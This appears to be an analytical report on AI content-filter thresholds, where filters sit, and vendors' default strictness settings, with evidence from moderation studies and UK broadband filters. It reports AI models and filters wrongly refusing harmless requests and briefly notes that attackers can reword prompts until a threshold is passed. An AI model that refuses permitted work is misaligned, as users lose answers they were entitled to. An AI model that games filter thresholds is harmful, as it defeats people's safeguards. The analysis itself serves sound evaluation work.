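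Google ties Gemini's filters to model versions, which prevents this kind of silent change. Google may still change the filter for a future model version, so developers face the risk when they upgrade. A flaw in a released filter also remains until the customer changes models. OpenAI's moderation scores can change while a developer's rules stay the same, although the company said in 2024 that the scores would be much more consistent across future versions. With either vendor, a developer can keep a fixed set of labelled examples and rescore it after every change.

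Changes in traffic are harder to notice. In a test on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that overall traffic changed too little to set off an alarm, even though the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by about 3 percentage points. The classifier also became more likely to miss toxic comments. A developer who tracks only total blocks could overlook such a shift.

A cut point set using English text can also produce more errors in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer, on tasks that included content safety. For each model, they found the confidence threshold above which 95% of its English answers were correct. At the same thresholds, 90.0% of answers were correct in Tamil and 90.6% in Swahili, so the error rate roughly doubled. Outside English, accuracy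 fell by 3.5 points on average but confidence by only 1.8. The mismatch was larger on safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

Setting a separate threshold for each language improves accuracy but can leave more items unanswered in some languages than in others. With 200 labelled examples per language, Du and colleagues brought accuracy back to 94.7%. But at thresholds strict enough for 95% accuracy, the models' confidence was high enough for an answer on only 60% of the Tamil items, compared with 85% in English. The thresholds needed can also differ widely between languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), which tested how well models recognise what a user is asking for, the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages and was 0.52 in English.

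### Who explains their thresholds

Anthropic discloses the most, including budgets, test data and refusal rates for several of its classifiers. As of November 2026, OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block, and its guide doesn't give the thresholds the service uses to flag content. The bands that Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe don't show how the companies weighed missing harmful content against blocking harmless content.

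Some secrecy is defensible, since an attacker who knows the exact threshold and can see the scores can keep rewording a request until it passes. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system for security reasons. But a budget and a refusal rate help an attacker little, and a customer can use them to estimate how many harmless requests a filter will block.

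## What stricter filters wrongly block

Most published tests run each filter at a single setting, so they don't show what a customer loses by choosing a stricter level. One study tested all three levels of Azure's filter on a chatbot's replies. The filter blocked about 10% of them at medium and 41% at low, the strictest level. People had rated only 11% of the replies as even mildly harmful.

### Filtering prompts, replies or both

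*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) also compared filtering the user's prompt, the model's reply, or both. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 harmless and harmful prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt with no outside filter, and people rated the severity of every prompt and reply. Anything rated medium or high counted as harmful. By that standard, 618 prompts but only 46 replies were harmful, because the models handled most harmful requests safely on their own.

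These are the results with Azure's filter at medium:

| Where the filter acts | Harmful replies shown | Harmless prompts blocked, of 632 | All requests blocked | Requests that got a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Prompt only | 16 | 41 (6.5%) | 622 | 48% |
| Reply only | 30 | 26 (4.1%) | 120 | 86% |
| Both | 12 | 65 (10.3%) | 651 | 46% |

The paper's own wrong-block rates are about half as high because it divides by all 1,250 requests, including the harmful ones.

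Filtering prompts prevented 30 harmful replies but blocked 622 requests, nearly all of which the model would have answered safely. Most of those requests were themselves harmful, so blocking them wasn't a mistake in the usual sense. The share of useful answers still falls sharply because Hu and colleagues count a refusal as useful if it addresses the request, and a filter's stock message doesn't.

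Filtering only replies works well when the model is already careful, though it let through almost twice as many harmful replies as filtering only prompts. The service also has to hold back each reply until the filter has checked it, and by then an AI agent may already have done something harmful.

The same pattern appeared with 5,654 public prompts, replies from GPT-5 and a different filter. Filtering only replies wrongly blocked 1.4% of requests, while 0.62% led to a harmful reply. Filtering only prompts wrongly blocked 2.0%, while 0.28% led to a harmful reply. Filtering both wrongly blocked 3.0%, while 0.19% led to a harmful reply.

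The researchers also replayed two days of real traffic, about 150,000 requests. Using only the reply filter instead of both filters avoided about 38 wrong blocks and let through about two more harmful replies. The switch is therefore worthwhile unless letting through a harmful reply is more than about 19 times as bad as a wrong block. On the 1,250 test prompts, the same switch avoided 39 wrong blocks but let through 18 more harmful replies, or only about two wrong blocks avoided for each additional harmful reply. The real-traffic figures are more relevant to a live service but less certain, because an automatic grader labeled the data.

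### Azure's three levels

Hu and colleagues repeated the test at Azure's low and high levels. They changed the definition of harmful to match, so at low anything rated low or above counts as harmful, and at high only the most severe content does. These rates are calculated from the paper's figures:

| Azure level | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies blocked |
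|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (most lenient) | 85% | 2.5% | 0 of 7 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 94% | 6.5% | 35% | 8.6% |
| Low (strictest) | 94% | 7% | 67% | 38% |

Moving the filter from medium to low hardly changes the wrong-block rate for prompts, but raises it from 8.6% to 38% for replies, even though at low only replies that people rated completely safe count as harmless. The filter may be worse at judging long texts. Hu and colleagues note that it is geared toward short, prompt-like text, and the replies averaged 205 words, compared with 19 for the prompts.

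Ordinary conversations would produce far fewer wrong blocks, because every prompt in this set touches on a sensitive subject. The result for the high level is also uncertain, since only seven replies were severe enough to count. Even so, the low level may not work well on replies just because it works well on prompts. Azure lets developers set the two separately.

### Rewriting a reply instead of blocking it

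A system can try to repair a reply that its filter flags. Hu and colleagues had a small language model either rewrite the reply or replace it with a refusal that addressed the user's request. The filter then checked the new text and blocked it if it still failed.

Of 120 flagged replies, 117 passed the second check, and human reviewers rated all 117 safe and relevant. The share of requests that got a useful answer rose from 86% to 95%, and no harmless prompt ended in a block. Rewriting didn't reduce the number of harmful replies shown, which stayed at 30, because the filter had never flagged them. The extra step took about half a second on average and applied only to flagged replies.

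Replacing a flagged reply with new text is clearly better for users than showing a stock message, but it doesn't undo the filter's mistakes. Human raters judged 104 of the 120 flagged replies harmless, so the system often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In one example, a user claimed that Hindus were unintelligent, and the model's original reply explained in detail why this was false. The system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes. Both versions count as useful. In some conversations related to self-harm, the new text left out crisis hotlines that the original had included.

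### Filters tested at one setting

*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 filters by their yes-or-no decisions because many commercial services, including Azure's and Amazon's, don't return a continuous score. Researchers could test each of the levels that Azure and Amazon offer, but few studies do. Testing a filter at only one setting can make it look better or worse just because its vendor chose a stricter threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) uses a fairer method for models that provide scores. It sets each model's threshold so that the model flags at most 5% of safe items, then compares how much harmful content each one catches.

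Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested whether filters would have stopped real failures. They reviewed over 700 incidents and collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot misbehaved. In one, Microsoft's chatbot Tay claimed that the Holocaust was made up. For each conversation they also wrote a version with the chatbot's replies corrected. They tested ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models, each at one setting. These are some of the results:

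| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Prompt Shield | 33 (49%) | 1 (1.5%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, instructed to moderate | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The paper's column of false positive rates gives lower figures for some systems, such as 40% for LLM Guard, because it measures the share of flags that were wrong rather than the share of safe conversations that were flagged.

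Strictness alone can't explain these differences. Azure caught more failures than Mistral with far fewer wrong flags, so it was the better filter on this set. GPT-4o did better still, but it had an advantage because its instructions listed the paper's own categories of harm. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which ordinary filters can't check. Le Jeune and colleagues also warn against using such a small set as a quantitative benchmark.

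Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that making a guardrail safer always reduces its usability. They work at Enkrypt AI, whose product is among those they rank. They report only F1 scores, but if every prompt in a test set has the same correct answer, as seems true of the sets below, the share of correct decisions can be calculated as F1 / (2 − F1).

On that assumption, Azure passed every harmless prompt in a set designed to look harmful, but caught only 0.5% of the attacks in a set called SAGE. Amazon Bedrock caught about 86% of those attacks, but blocked about 12% of the harmless prompts in the first set and 94% of the prompts in a public collection for ChatGPT. A developer would quickly notice the 94% block rate, but a test that used only attacks would not have revealed it.

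GPT-4o did better than Bedrock on both SAGE and the look-alikes, so a safer filter isn't always less usable. But GPT-4o took about a second per prompt, compared with 0.2 seconds for Bedrock, so a better filter sometimes needs more time and computing power.

### Do safer systems refuse more?

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) plotted safety against refusal for image generators. It used 1,785 harmful prompts and 1,800 harmless ones that sound risky, such as a request for a Minecraft tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks. It counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture.

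| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with safety checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, web | 51.7% | 82.5% |

The refusal rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse. They also set FLUX's safety tolerance to its lowest value, presumably the strictest, so its refusal rates may not apply to the default setting.

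Safety and wrongful refusal rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But DALL-E 3's API did better than Imagen and FLUX on both measures, so those two models could in principle become safer and wrongly refuse less. FLUX refused 86.5% of harmless prompts that mentioned violence. It also refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities (72.5%) than harmful ones (58.4%), which suggests it reacts to the wrong features.

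Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting harmless prompts before sending them. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut refusals by the web version of DALL-E 3 from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so the resulting image may not be what the user wanted.

Across 21 language models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

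The two findings are compatible because both studies compare different systems, and some systems distinguish harmful from harmless content better than others. Switching to a better product may reduce both misses and wrong blocks, but choosing among one product's presets still means trading one against the other.

### Why the best level on one test may not suit another

In *Aetheria*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared their own moderation system with several others, including Azure's filter. They set Azure's threshold by experiment at severity 2, which is stricter than its usual medium level, and give no results for the other levels. At severity 2, the filter caught 40% of harmful texts and 15% of harmful images. Its reported precision implies that it wrongly blocked about 7% of harmless texts and 5% of harmless images.

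The test set probably favours a strict level. Half of its texts are harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic. Their harm is also deliberately subtle, so Azure likely rates many of them as low severity, which only a strict level blocks. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same error rates would produce 400 correct blocks and about 70,000 wrong ones per million requests.

Error rates also change with the content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024 on four collections of hateful and harmless text. The Perspective API wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless texts in one collection and missed 75% of the hateful ones. In another, it wrongly flagged 42% and missed 21%. It would therefore need a lower threshold for the first collection and a higher one for the second. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged between 5.6% and 41.1% of harmless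 texts, depending on the collection.

An update to the underlying model is another reason to retest a threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) treats a classifier as damaged if, after an update, its wrong-flag rate at the old threshold at least doubles or falls by at least half.

### Whose harmless text gets blocked

Wrong blocks affect some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues found that the moderation services relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "gay", "Jews" or "Muslim". Google's text moderation service was the most extreme case. Given 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385, so at least 185 of the harmless texts were wrongly flagged.

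To isolate the effect of a single word, the researchers swapped terms for minority groups with terms for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences scored 0.24 higher on average with "gay" than with the majority term. An increase of that size would move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. The effect was small or absent for terms for Asian and Latino people.

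The researchers also read a sample of 928 wrong flags from two of the collections and sorted them by probable cause. These are some of the categories, as shares of each service's wrong flags:

| Cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence that names a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Reply that argues against hate | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
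| Slur reclaimed by the group itself | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 7% | 1% | 6% | 5% |

The dialect row doesn't show how often the services block people who write in a dialect such as African American English. If only 1% of harmless texts used dialect but 7% of wrong flags did, those writers would get about seven times their share of wrong flags. The paper doesn't report the share of harmless texts written in dialect, which is needed to work this out. The coders judged 2% to 13% of the "wrong" flags to be hateful, depending on the service, so some of those flags were correct. The Microsoft service in this test was the older Content Moderator, not the Azure filter in the other studies.

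Stricter thresholds would probably make this inequality worse. Much of the hate speech that the services missed was implicit and named no group directly, so it scored low. Harmless sentences that name a group often score higher. Lowering the threshold would therefore block many of these harmless sentences before it caught the implicit attacks on the same groups.

### How safeguards add up

A request has to pass every safeguard in a product, so wrong blocks accumulate. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the prompt filter alone blocked 41 harmless prompts and the reply filter alone blocked 26. Together they blocked 65, because only two prompts triggered both. The filters overlapped much more on harmful replies. The prompt filter alone prevented 30 and the reply filter alone prevented 16, but together they prevented only 34. Adding the reply filter to the prompt filter stopped four more harmful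 replies and blocked 24 more harmless prompts.

A model can refuse harmless prompts even when the filter lets them through. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the least cautious model refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and the most cautious refused 40.7%. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, independently of what the model does, a product using the first model would turn away about 2.3% of them and a product using the second about 41.9%. Switching the filter off would remove nearly all the wrong refusals in the first product but hardly any in the second.

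Stacking may also explain part of the gap between the two versions of DALL-E 3. The web version runs inside ChatGPT, so the chat model can refuse a request before the image generator receives it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the web version has the same filters as the other version but with stricter rules, though they couldn't check. A developer whose users complain about refusals should find out which layer is responsible before loosening a filter.

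## Which level becomes the default

As of October 2026, Google ships its current Gemini models with the adjustable filters off. Microsoft's Azure has a similar filter, but as of February 2025 it blocked medium-severity content by default, and few customers could turn it off. Google once blocked content by default too, at its strictest level for some categories.

### From Block most to Off at Google

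The PaLM API, Google's service for developers before Gemini, had six adjustable categories. By default, Google applied Block most to derogatory and toxic content, and Block some to sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content. The medical category covered anything "related to medical topics", so the default could have stopped a harmless question about a headache. Google's examples of products that might need a different level included a study app for medical exams and a tool for screenwriters.

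Google's defaults then became steadily more permissive:

| Date of documentation | Models | Default for the adjustable filters |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | PaLM API | Block most for two categories, Block some for four |
| July 2024 | Early Gemini models | Block some |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and 1.5 Flash-002 | No filters applied |
| November 2025 | Newer stable Gemini models | Block none, with exceptions for election content |
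| November 2025 | Other Gemini models | Block some, with exceptions for election content |
| October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | Off |

In July 2024, Google still told people that they could adjust the filters in AI Studio but not turn them off. Two months later, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that Google would no longer apply the filters by default to its new 1.5 models, "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use case."

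Block none and Off both let everything through, but Block none still returns a safety rating for each reply and Off does not, according to Google's October 2026 guide for app developers. Current Gemini models default to Off, so a developer who keeps the default has no record of what a filter would have blocked, which makes it harder to judge whether the app needs one.

When the default was Block some, Google described it as suitable for most uses and told developers to adjust it only if they consistently needed to. As of October 2026, the default is Off, and Google gives almost the same advice about it.

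### Is the model safe enough on its own?

Google says it leaves the filters off because of "the model's inherent safety". Developers train models to decline many harmful requests, and Google also has fixed protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

This is a good reason if the model rarely produces anything harmful. A safer model gives the filter fewer harmful replies to catch, but the filter still wrongly blocks about as many harmless ones. With the invented medium filter from earlier, cutting harmful replies from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would raise wrong blocks per catch from about 3.7 to about 37.

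Training can make a large difference to how safely a model responds. In the test by Hu and colleagues, OpenAI's models answered most harmful prompts safely without any outside filter. Google's guides to the safety settings include no comparable figures for Gemini.

Google is less confident in its July 2026 guide for Google Cloud, where it warns that its models "can still generate harmful responses, especially when they're explicitly prompted", and recommends the filters as further protection. At today's default, the user in the stubbed-toe sample would have received the insults. Those insults were aimed at the universe and would have hurt nobody, but an instruction to be as mean as possible might do harm in a chatbot for teenagers.

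The argument is weakest for deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past safeguards, including the model's training, so that training is a poor reason to go without a separate check. As of October 2026, one of the Gemini API's five adjustable filters screens for jailbreaks, and by Google's general rule it is also off unless the developer sets it. The developer of an app that attracts many attackers should probably turn this filter on, even if the other four stay off.

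### Stated reasons and guesses

Google has justified its permissive defaults by saying that developers should choose for themselves and that the models are already safe. McKay writes in *Google's New Gemini AI Models are Faster, Cheaper, and More Powerful* that Google also changed the filters in response to developer feedback. But Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick attribute the new models' more concise style to that feedback, not the filter change.

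McKay may still be right. In the forum thread *Has anyone tried Gemini 1.5 pro 002 yet?*, one user wished Google would remove "the Censor thing" from AI Studio, and Willison, who writes a blog about language models, called the new default "a welcome change". Competition may also have mattered, since Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than half in the same announcement. But Google didn't connect the filter change to complaints or competitors in that announcement, so both explanations are guesses.

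Google also said in the announcement that the new models would refuse less often while still upholding its content policies. It was therefore making the models themselves less restrictive at the same time as it removed the default filters, not simply replacing the filters with the models' own refusals. This doesn't show that the models became unsafe, because many of the earlier refusals may have been mistakes.

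Some developers noticed little improvement. One user in the same forum thread reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 cut off its reply after the first word even with no filters, and wondered if this was a bug. RandomGuy, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, complained that the newer model still blocked strong language in creative writing with the settings turned off.

Setting a level explicitly didn't guarantee stable results either. The user ChrisMICDUP kept the same code and message when moving from version 001 to 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the safety ratings changed. The newer version rated the message low or negligible in every category. According to a reply on Google's community forum, the cause was probably a change in the filters.

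### What other vendors ship

According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* (copy of February 2025), Azure's default blocks medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and replies. Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* (copy of October 2024) gives a default of low, the strictest level, for the image generators DALL-E 2 and 3, and medium for GPT-4o, listed with them as a vision model. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference.

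Azure also sets defaults for its filters that have no levels. As of February 2025, its jailbreak check was on by default, whereas the one in the current Gemini API is off. Azure's check for malicious instructions hidden in documents was off by default, perhaps because it works only if developers format the documents in a particular way.

Azure makes its main filters unusually hard to turn off. By February 2025, customers needed Microsoft's approval to do so, and only existing managed customers were eligible. For most customers, the most lenient option was therefore the high level.

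The Amazon Bedrock console defaults to medium strength for the five categories of harmful content and high strength for prompt attacks, according to Turbot's *Policy*, the documentation for a tool that checks companies' cloud settings. This account comes from Turbot, not Amazon. The defaults affect only customers who create a guardrail, Amazon's term for a set of filters and other controls.

Image services also have different defaults. In November 2026, OpenAI's default for its GPT Image models was still "auto", which it described as "standard filtering" when it released the first of those models to developers. As of June 2026, Black Forest Labs sets its default at 2, slightly toward the strict end of its scale.

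Bria, another image company, leaves moderation off unless a developer asks for it. Bria's *Content Moderation* justifies this much as Google does, by pointing to safety in the model itself, though Bria relies on training data chosen to exclude harmful content. That helps with pictures the model creates from scratch, but not when a user uploads a harmful picture for editing, which the optional filter could catch. The filter also covers swimwear, alcoholic drinks and kissing on the lips, so having it on by default would probably block many ordinary advertisements, though Bria doesn't give this as a reason for leaving it off.

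Cohere's language models Command R7B and Command A default to the "contextual" safety mode rather than "strict". "Contextual" is also the only mode available when these models use tools or retrieve documents.

| Product and date of documentation | Default | Can customers turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, Gemini 2.5 and later, October 2026 | Off | Already off |
| Azure OpenAI text models, February 2025 | Medium | Only with approval |
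| Azure DALL-E 2 and 3, October 2024 | Low, the strictest level | Only with approval |
| Amazon Bedrock, undated, according to Turbot | Medium; high for prompt attacks | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT Image, November 2026 | Auto, the stricter of two levels | No |
| FLUX, June 2026 | 2, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 5 | No |
| Cohere Command R7B and Command A, undated | Contextual | No |
| Bria, undated | Off | Already off |

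Google, Microsoft and Amazon each offer three blocking levels, but none uses the most lenient one as the default for its text models. Microsoft and Amazon chose the middle level, and Google went from the middle level to no blocking. Google's most lenient level, Block few, would still stop the content its filter rates most likely to be harmful, with fewer wrong blocks than the middle level, Block some. Google doesn't explain why it skipped Block few.

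### Defaults that apply only after opting in

Some defaults apply only once a developer has turned a safeguard on. Schramowski and colleagues didn't name a default among their four guidance presets, but all five default values in the Diffusers version match the Medium preset. Diffusers is Hugging Face's software library for diffusion models.

A developer gets this default only by choosing the "safe" version of Stable Diffusion in the library. The standard version doesn't use safety guidance, so most people get none by default. Hugging Face has also deprecated the safe version. It still works, but Hugging Face no longer tests it or accepts changes to it, and anyone who has problems with it has to go back to an older version of the library.

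As of June 2025, another Google Cloud service applied the strict Block most level to every category if a developer enabled its safety filter without choosing any levels. If the developer set levels for some categories, only those settings applied, so someone who wanted to relax the filter for one category could have accidentally lost the protection in all the others.

### How defaults change on the way to the user

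Companies that resell access to a model can set their own defaults. Replicate hosts openly released image generators, which people can use through its website or its API. According to Replicate's *Safety checking* (copy of January 2025), the website keeps a safety checker on for SDXL, Flux and models built from them. The checker is also on by default in the API, where the option for disabling it is set to "false", but developers can change this setting. Replicate lets them do so because the checker, though it protects users, sometimes flags safe images, and developers may want to use a different one.

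Eachlabs, a similar service, also keeps its checker on by default and lets developers disable it for some models. Its ban on child sexual abuse material applies even when the checker is off. It makes sense to treat the website and the API differently, because anyone can visit a website, while API users have at least had to write some code.

A tool can also leave out a setting that the vendor offers. ComfyUI is a program in which people make images by connecting boxes called nodes. ComfyUI's published code for its gpt-image-1 node lets users choose the image's size, quality and background, but not the moderation level. The node presumably uses OpenAI's default, auto, so a user who wants the low setting needs a different tool.

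Even products from the same company can differ in strictness. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that gpt-image-2 refused requests through the API at the low moderation setting, although ChatGPT always completed them. This is a single complaint, but it suggests that strictness depends on more than the moderation level.

A clearer difference of this kind existed in November 2025. For most Gemini models, Google set the filter for election-related content to "Block most" only in AI Studio. A developer testing election questions there could have seen blocks that wouldn't happen in the finished app.

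Developers can also misunderstand the default because the documentation contradicts itself. Google's July 2026 guide for Google Cloud lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but its instructions for sending direct requests list "Block some" as the default, in a section whose example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who read only those instructions would think a filter was on when it probably wasn't.

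Google's documentation has repeatedly given contradictory or outdated defaults. Its November 2025 guide for the Gemini API gave both Block some and Block none as the default for newer stable models. *Understand and use safety settings* (March 2025 copy) still described medium-level blocking as the default six months after Google had stopped applying it to new models. Google probably changed the defaults and missed some of the old text. A developer who needs a particular level should set it explicitly, even if it appears to be the default.

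### The case for strict defaults

A strict default protects people who don't know that a setting exists, and its mistakes are easier to discover and correct than those of a lenient one. A user whose request is wrongly blocked sees an error and can look for a way to change the level, but nothing prompts a user to look for a stricter level when the filter is off.

Many of the developers who use an API can read the documentation and test their apps before release. They still depend on the documentation being right, and their ability to check doesn't help people who use a tool whose builder never considered the setting.

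Children are another reason for a strict default. An API provider usually doesn't know who uses its customers' apps, and some developers will build an app without expecting children to use it. Fixed protections block the worst material, such as child sexual abuse images, but legal pornography falls under the adjustable filters. Setting the default by age would protect children without restricting adults, as SafeSearch does in web search. An API provider could do this only if apps passed on some information about their users' ages.

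The law on defaults for minors mostly concerns consumer platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect those users' privacy, safety and security, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend protective default settings, such as private accounts. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and shares it with the public. A social network with a built-in image generator fits that definition, but a company that only sells developers access to a model probably doesn't, so the guidelines are more likely to affect the default in a finished app than in the API behind it.

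A strict default might also reduce a vendor's legal risk, because a customer who turns a filter off has clearly made a choice. The vendors here don't give this as their reason, and their terms already put much of the responsibility on customers. Microsoft holds customers responsible for making sure their apps follow its code of conduct. Google reminds developers who choose "less restrictive settings", such as Block few, that its rules on prohibited uses still apply. Google's default for current models is less restrictive than Block few.

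### The case for permissive defaults

The main drawback of a strict default is that it wrongly blocks content for everyone who leaves the setting alone. In the test by Hu and colleagues, wrongly blocked replies rose steeply at Azure's strictest level. This is a strong argument against Block most as a general default, but a weaker one for Off, because a vendor could choose a lenient blocking level instead.

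Professional users often need material that a general filter would stop. A screenwriter may need violent scenes, and an app that trains staff to recognise harassment has to show them examples of it. But these customers are also the most likely to know about the setting, and changing it usually takes a line or two of code. A strict default is only a small inconvenience to them if they are free to change it. It is a much bigger problem on Azure, where most customers can't turn the filter off, so the default and the rules for changing it need to be judged together.

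The argument that the model is already safe depends on which model the customer uses. Google makes both Gemini and its filters, so it can adjust one to suit the other. Amazon's filters have to work with several companies' models, and those models may differ greatly in what they refuse. That could be one reason Amazon still suggests a medium level while Google has turned its filters off, though neither company has said so.

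## How defaults change what developers and users do

People choose an option more often when it is the default, but the size of the effect varies widely. The closest evidence on content filters comes from British broadband. A year after the provider Sky launched a family filter, only 3% of its existing customers had switched it on. Sky then emailed customers who hadn't made a choice and turned the filter on for those who didn't reply. Of the customers it contacted, 62% ended up with parental controls. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for generative AI.

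### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people stick with defaults. Changing a default takes effort. People may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, which people tend to mind more than they enjoy an equal gain.

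A developer who leaves Gemini's filters off may not want to read the documentation, may assume Google thinks most apps don't need a filter, or may see a filter as taking away replies that the app now returns. If the filters had been on from the start, the same developer might instead see switching them off as giving up protection.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets comparing opt-in with opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. For example, if 40% of people would tick an empty box, about 67% would leave a pre-ticked box ticked.

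The effects varied widely around the average. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and probably smaller for environmental choices.

Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three reasons. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or the existing state of affairs, but their effect didn't clearly vary with the effort rating. Effort may still matter, because few of the experiments varied it much. Chile made opting out of organ donation harder by replacing a checkbox with a notarized statement. Azure requires customers to get approval before turning a filter off, which is closer to the notarized statement, so these experiments are a poor guide to the effect of Azure's rule.

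### Corrections for publication bias

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, which can inflate the average effect across published studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adjusting for the missing studies raised their estimate to 0.80, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

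Later work on nudges in general is less encouraging. Nudges change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, and defaults are one kind. A large 2022 review put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data and got 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the reanalysis used only the most precise result from each study. The evidence was too weak to show whether the true average for this group is above zero.

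Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found a corrected average effect near zero but named defaults as an exception. They cite only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this exception, so their paper isn't independent support for it.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that a near-zero average is misleading when effects differ so much. The correction models assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, the scarcity of negative effects in published studies implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data fit equally well if most nudges do very little and a few work well. This objection is fair, and defaults could easily be among the few that work well. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*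 (2023) estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58, but this estimate rests on only 14 effects and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00.

None of these corrections covers defaults alone. The 27-point figure may well be too high for a typical default. Applying it to an AI filter without evidence from a similar case would be unwise.

### British family filters

In 2013 Britain's four largest broadband providers agreed with the government to offer filters that block pornography and other adult material on every device in the home. New customers were supposed to face an unavoidable question about the filter during setup. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then reported how many households used one. Open Rights Group's *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters* gives the 2014 figures for new customers, and ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content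 Filters* (2015) gives those for new and existing customers together:

| Provider | New customers, 2014 report | All customers, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Virgin Media | 4% | 12.4% |
| BT | 5% | 6% |

By 2015 Sky was turning the filter on for existing customers who didn't respond, but BT was not. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016), said Sky's "default-on" model and BT's "active choice" had produced radically different results.

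Other differences between the providers complicate the comparison. BT said take-up was 36% in its households with children, according to a BBC story archived by News Sniffer, compared with 6% overall. A provider with more families among its customers would therefore have higher take-up whatever its default. At Virgin Media, about 65% of new customers never saw the question, mainly because the engineers installing the connection clicked past it. If the 4% counts all new customers, take-up among those who saw the question was about 11%.

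"Active choice" also had a default. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Netizens Unmoved by ISP-level Porn Filters*, customers who clicked "next" during setup got the filter. Yet 8% or fewer of new customers at BT, Sky and Virgin Media had it. TalkTalk credited its higher figure to a pre-ticked box, but that can't be the whole explanation if its rivals also preselected the filter. TalkTalk had offered filters since 2011, longer than the others.

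Comparing the same provider before and after it changed its default avoids some of these problems. Take-up of TalkTalk's filters was 20% when it first asked customers to choose and 36% after it began pre-ticking the box. This 16-point rise is smaller than the average in the meta-analysis, and part of it may come from publicity about filters in the intervening years.

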